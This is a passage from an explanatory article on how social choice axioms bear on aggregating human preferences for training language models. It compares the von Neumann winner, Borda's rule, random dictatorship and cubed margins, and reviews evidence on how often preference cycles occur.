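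How the designer asks people to reconsider their choices can also decide the result. In the population with the same matrix as the 100 raters but 85 inconsistent members, 55 people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the designer asks each of them to reconsider only the choice between A and C, and all 55 reverse it. A then beats both other answers and gets probability 1. If they instead reconsider and reverse only the choice between A and B, B gets probability 1. If they reconsider and reverse only the choice between B and C, C gets probability 1. The designer can avoid this steering by showing all three comparisons together and letting each person decide which to change, if any.

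If all 100 raters are consistent, each of them confirms the same ranking and the cycle remains.

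## Whether axioms can make the remaining choices

When each person's preferences are consistent but the group's form a cycle, asking people again doesn't help, so the designer still needs a rule. Defenders of the von Neumann winner have a good reply to the charge that their rule is arbitrary. They start from axioms, which are general principles for a fair rule, and prove that only one rule satisfies them all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe alignment as choosing a rule for its properties, then training the model to imitate it.

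### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result of this kind leaves no acceptable rule. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. He required the rule to rank x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that Borda's rule violates. He proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets these requirements, meaning that the collective ranking always follows one particular person's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

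Majority voting satisfies both of Arrow's conditions, but for the 100 raters it produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The von Neumann winner is a lottery rather than a ranking, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, but that alone is no reason to prefer it to any other lottery.

### Merged groups and copied answers

Brandl and colleagues give such a reason, based on two axioms. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when merged. Composition-consistency concerns versions of an answer, meaning answers that every rater ranks next to each other. Adding a version of one answer should not change the probability of any other answer, and the versions should split their combined probability in the same proportions as if they were the only answers available.

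Suppose that A comes in a formal and a plain wording, that every rater ranks the two next to each other, and that 60 of the 100 raters prefer the formal one. If these were the only two answers, the formal one would get probability 1. The full lottery therefore gives it all of A's 4/7 and leaves B at 1/7 and C at 2/7.

Brandl and colleagues point out that the axioms also protect against manipulation by whoever runs the vote. Without them, an organiser might change the result by dividing the voters into groups or by adding variants of an option.

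The von Neumann winner satisfies population-consistency because merging two groups averages their margins, so a lottery that no rival beats in either group remains unbeaten in the merged group. Shi and colleagues found that many payoffs respect Condorcet winners and the Smith set, so those properties cannot single out plain shares as the payoff. Population-consistency narrows the choice by ruling out some of the others, such as cubed margins.

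To see how, take two equally large groups. In both, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 55 to 45. They differ over a fourth answer, D:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share against D, per cent | 65 | 40 | 52.5 |
| B's share against D, per cent | 40 | 65 | 52.5 |
| C's share against D, per cent | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With cubed margins, an equal mixture of A, B and C beats D in each group, so both groups choose that mixture. The merged group instead chooses a mixture of 88 per cent A, 11 per cent D and 1 per cent C, with no B. Brandl and colleagues note that cubed margins cause no such conflict with three or fewer answers, so the 100 raters could not have revealed it.

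Brandl and colleagues prove that the von Neumann winner is the only rule that satisfies both axioms, given some background conditions. The rule must treat all raters alike and depend only on the share of raters with each ranking. It must nearly always choose a single lottery, and its choice must not change erratically when those shares change slightly. If it accepts two lotteries, it must accept any mixture of them. Finally, when everyone prefers the same one of two answers, it must choose that answer. The proof needs this last condition because a rule that reversed every ranking before finding the von Neumann winner would satisfy all the others.

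The original proof treats the electorate as a set of proportions. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof to a finite number of voters and shows that the theorem needs an infinite supply of possible options, even though each vote involves only finitely many. With a finite supply of five or more options, some other rules satisfy both axioms, but any lottery they choose is still approximately a von Neumann winner. A language model with a limit on the length of its answers has a finite supply, so the theorem holds only approximately for it.

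No rule that only names winning answers can satisfy both axioms. Borda's rule satisfies population-consistency, but adding copies of an answer can change its result. Any rule that names winners and always respects a Condorcet winner violates population-consistency, which can be shown with three options and electorates of up to nine voters. The lottery satisfies population-consistency and also respects Condorcet winners.

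### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

The other argument applies Arrow's conditions to preferences between lotteries. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) drops his requirement that collective preferences form a ranking and requires only enough regularity to guarantee that there is always a best lottery. With at least five options and equal treatment of all voters, exactly one rule then satisfies unanimity and independence. Under this rule, one lottery is collectively preferred to another if a random voter is more likely to prefer a draw from the first than a draw from the second. NLHF uses the same comparison, and the best lottery under it is the von Neumann winner.

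Equal treatment is essential to the result. Without it, Arrow's other conditions allow the designer to give each voter any positive weight.

The theorem also restricts what voters may want. Suppose a rater ranks answer A slightly above B, and puts C last because she thinks it is dangerous. She would rather have B for certain than a coin toss between A and C. The theorem requires her to be indifferent, because the toss is as likely to give her something better than B as something worse. Brandl and Brandt prove that this restriction is unavoidable. If voters can show how strongly they feel through their choices between lotteries, no rule that treats them equally can satisfy Arrow's conditions. A designer who accepts the axioms must therefore ignore how dangerous this rater thinks C is.

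The restriction can even make a consistent person's preferences cyclic. Suppose someone ranks four answers A, B, C, D and compares three lotteries:

- C for certain
- A with probability 40 per cent, otherwise D
- B with probability 60 per cent, otherwise D

Choosing C for certain gives a better answer than the mixture of A and D 60 per cent of the time. The mixture of A and D does better than the mixture of B and D 40 per cent of the time and worse 36 per cent. The mixture of B and D does better than C 60 per cent of the time, so these preferences form a cycle. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people showed such cycles, and argue that cycles don't prevent rational choice if a best lottery always exists.

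They illustrate the rule with 100 delegates who must divide a national budget. Three of the four proposals form a cycle, and the rule combines those three in proportions of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. This mixture is a real compromise because every department gets a blended amount, but a chatbot user would get only one answer drawn from the mixture.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms give a reason to use plain shares instead of cubed margins. They also justify discarding everything except the preference matrix, because the rule they select uses only that matrix.

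Population-consistency even gives a reason to count a tie as half a win for each answer. Suppose that in one group of 100, nobody is indifferent and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 55 to 45. In another group of 100, 50 people are indifferent between A and B, and the rest prefer A by 30 to 20. B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. If the designer drops ties, the three margins are equal within each group, so both groups choose an equal mixture. But in the merged group, A's margin over B is 13.3 points and the other two margins are 15, so C's probability falls to 31 per cent. Half-wins avoid this problem because each margin is then calculated over all raters, so the merged group's margin is the average of the two groups' margins, weighted by group size.

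The theorems take the electorate and the available answers as given. With all 100 raters, the lottery gives A 57 per cent. Without the 15 who rank the answers B, A, C, it gives A 29 per cent. Both results satisfy every axiom, because population-consistency relates the results for different groups without determining which group to ask. Composition-consistency covers exact copies but doesn't determine whether to include C. The theorems apply equally to a judge's wrong predictions and the raters' true shares. A pull towards a reference policy breaks one of the background conditions, since the model sometimes gives B even if everyone prefers A.

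It also matters whether the result is a ranking or a lottery. Brandl and colleagues recall that Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick studied rules that produce rankings, and found that strong versions of population-consistency and of respect for Condorcet winners single out the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. For the 100 raters, that ranking is A, then B, then C. Similar principles therefore support always giving A if the designer wants a ranking, and a mixture if she wants a lottery.

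### Random dictatorship

A designer who cares most about honest answers might want a strategyproof rule, meaning one where nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Brandl and colleagues recount a result that follows from Allan Gibbard's 1977 work: only random dictatorship is strategyproof and also never picks an answer when everyone prefers some other answer. It draws one rater at random and picks that person's first choice. A rater's report matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets her first choice by reporting it honestly. For the 100 raters, random dictatorship picks A with probability 0.30, B with 0.40 and C with 0.30.

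The von Neumann winner can reward dishonesty. Suppose that five of the 30 raters who rank the answers A, B, C claim to prefer B to A. A's lead over B shrinks from 20 points to 10, which raises the probability of A, their favourite, from 0.57 to 0.67 and lowers that of C, their least favourite, from 0.29 to 0.17. Brandl and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate the lottery when there is a Condorcet winner, so raters can gain from dishonesty only when majorities form a cycle.

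| Rule | Result for the 100 raters | Population-consistent | Unaffected by exact copies | Respects Condorcet winners | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule | B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | 0.30 A, 0.40 B, 0.30 C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cubed margins | 0.88 A, 0.01 B, 0.11 C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Von Neumann winner | 0.57 A, 0.14 B, 0.29 C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

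Random dictatorship and the von Neumann winner differ only in the last two columns. If 51 per cent of raters prefer x to y, random dictatorship gives x 51 per cent of the time, while the von Neumann winner always gives x. Someone who thinks a narrow majority should not always get its way has a principled reason to reject the requirement to respect Condorcet winners.

Random dictatorship has drawbacks of its own. Among the 100 raters, always giving A would beat it by 52.5 to 47.5. Random dictatorship also gives some probability to any answer that even one rater ranks first, however harmful the others think it is. And it requires people's first choices, which the preference matrix doesn't record.

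Wojtowicz and colleagues apply random dictatorship to alignment. They assume that each person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features and that the model chooses between two answers to each query. Under these assumptions, training can build the lottery over people into a single model that gives everyone the same expected benefit as drawing a person at random. But random dictatorship is no longer the only strategyproof option, because Gibbard's result assumes that people may have a wider range of preferences than these assumptions allow. A separate majority vote on each query is also strategyproof.

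Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They found no such pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the losses were limited. The designer still has to set each person's chance of being drawn, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the designer power.

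### Whether the method matters in practice

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that when reasonable voting methods produce different winners from the same votes, and nobody can show that one method is correct, the result does not express the will of the people. He still thought elections were useful because they let voters remove officials. His argument fits the 100 raters well, since reasonable rules support A, B and several mixtures. The axioms don't answer him completely, because people who disagree about rules can also disagree about axioms.

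Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that such cases are rare. He re-examined Riker's historical examples of cycles and disputed nearly all of them. He also argued that people's actual preferences are similar enough that reasonable methods usually agree.

Evidence from elections mostly supports Mackie. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies published between 1955 and 2009, which concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread.

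*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined a varied collection of "elections", including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. Of these, 86 per cent had a Condorcet winner, and every voting rule tested chose that winner at least 88 per cent of the time. Another 8 per cent had an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to another, which implies a cycle. Among rankings of cities, that share was 35 per cent.

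These results weaken one argument for game-theoretic training and one against it. If cycles are rare, the lottery's ability to handle them and the proportions it uses seldom matter. The choice between the majority's answer and a proportional mixture remains, because it arises even when there are only two answers.

Evidence about AI is harder to interpret. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in the rankings of language models on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a knowledge test. But the "voters" were six measurements, such as accuracy, running time and output length. A subject counted as cyclic if any three measurements produced a cycle among any three models. This suggests that conflicting criteria easily produce cycles, but doesn't measure how often people's preferences do.

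An election also has far fewer candidates than a prompt has possible answers. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science. The probability of a Condorcet winner was 98 per cent with three options and 59 per cent with 50.

Liu and colleagues give much more pessimistic estimates for large sets of answers. With three answers, they found a cycle in about 6 per cent of randomly chosen populations. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. One version of the proof assumes that every ranking is equally likely, an assumption other researchers have criticised for making Condorcet winners seem rarer than they are.

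A more general version gives each answer y a positive weight λ(y). Each rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The probability that a rater ranks y above z is then

λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with log λ(y) as the reward. If the weights differ, a large enough panel will therefore almost certainly rank the answers by weight, with no cycles. The theorem has cycles because the number of raters stays fixed while the number of answers grows, and because the weights stay within fixed limits, so many answers are close in quality. These cycles depend on which few raters happened to be asked. A developer with only a few judgements per pair could find many cycles in the data, even if a single reward model would fit the whole population perfectly.
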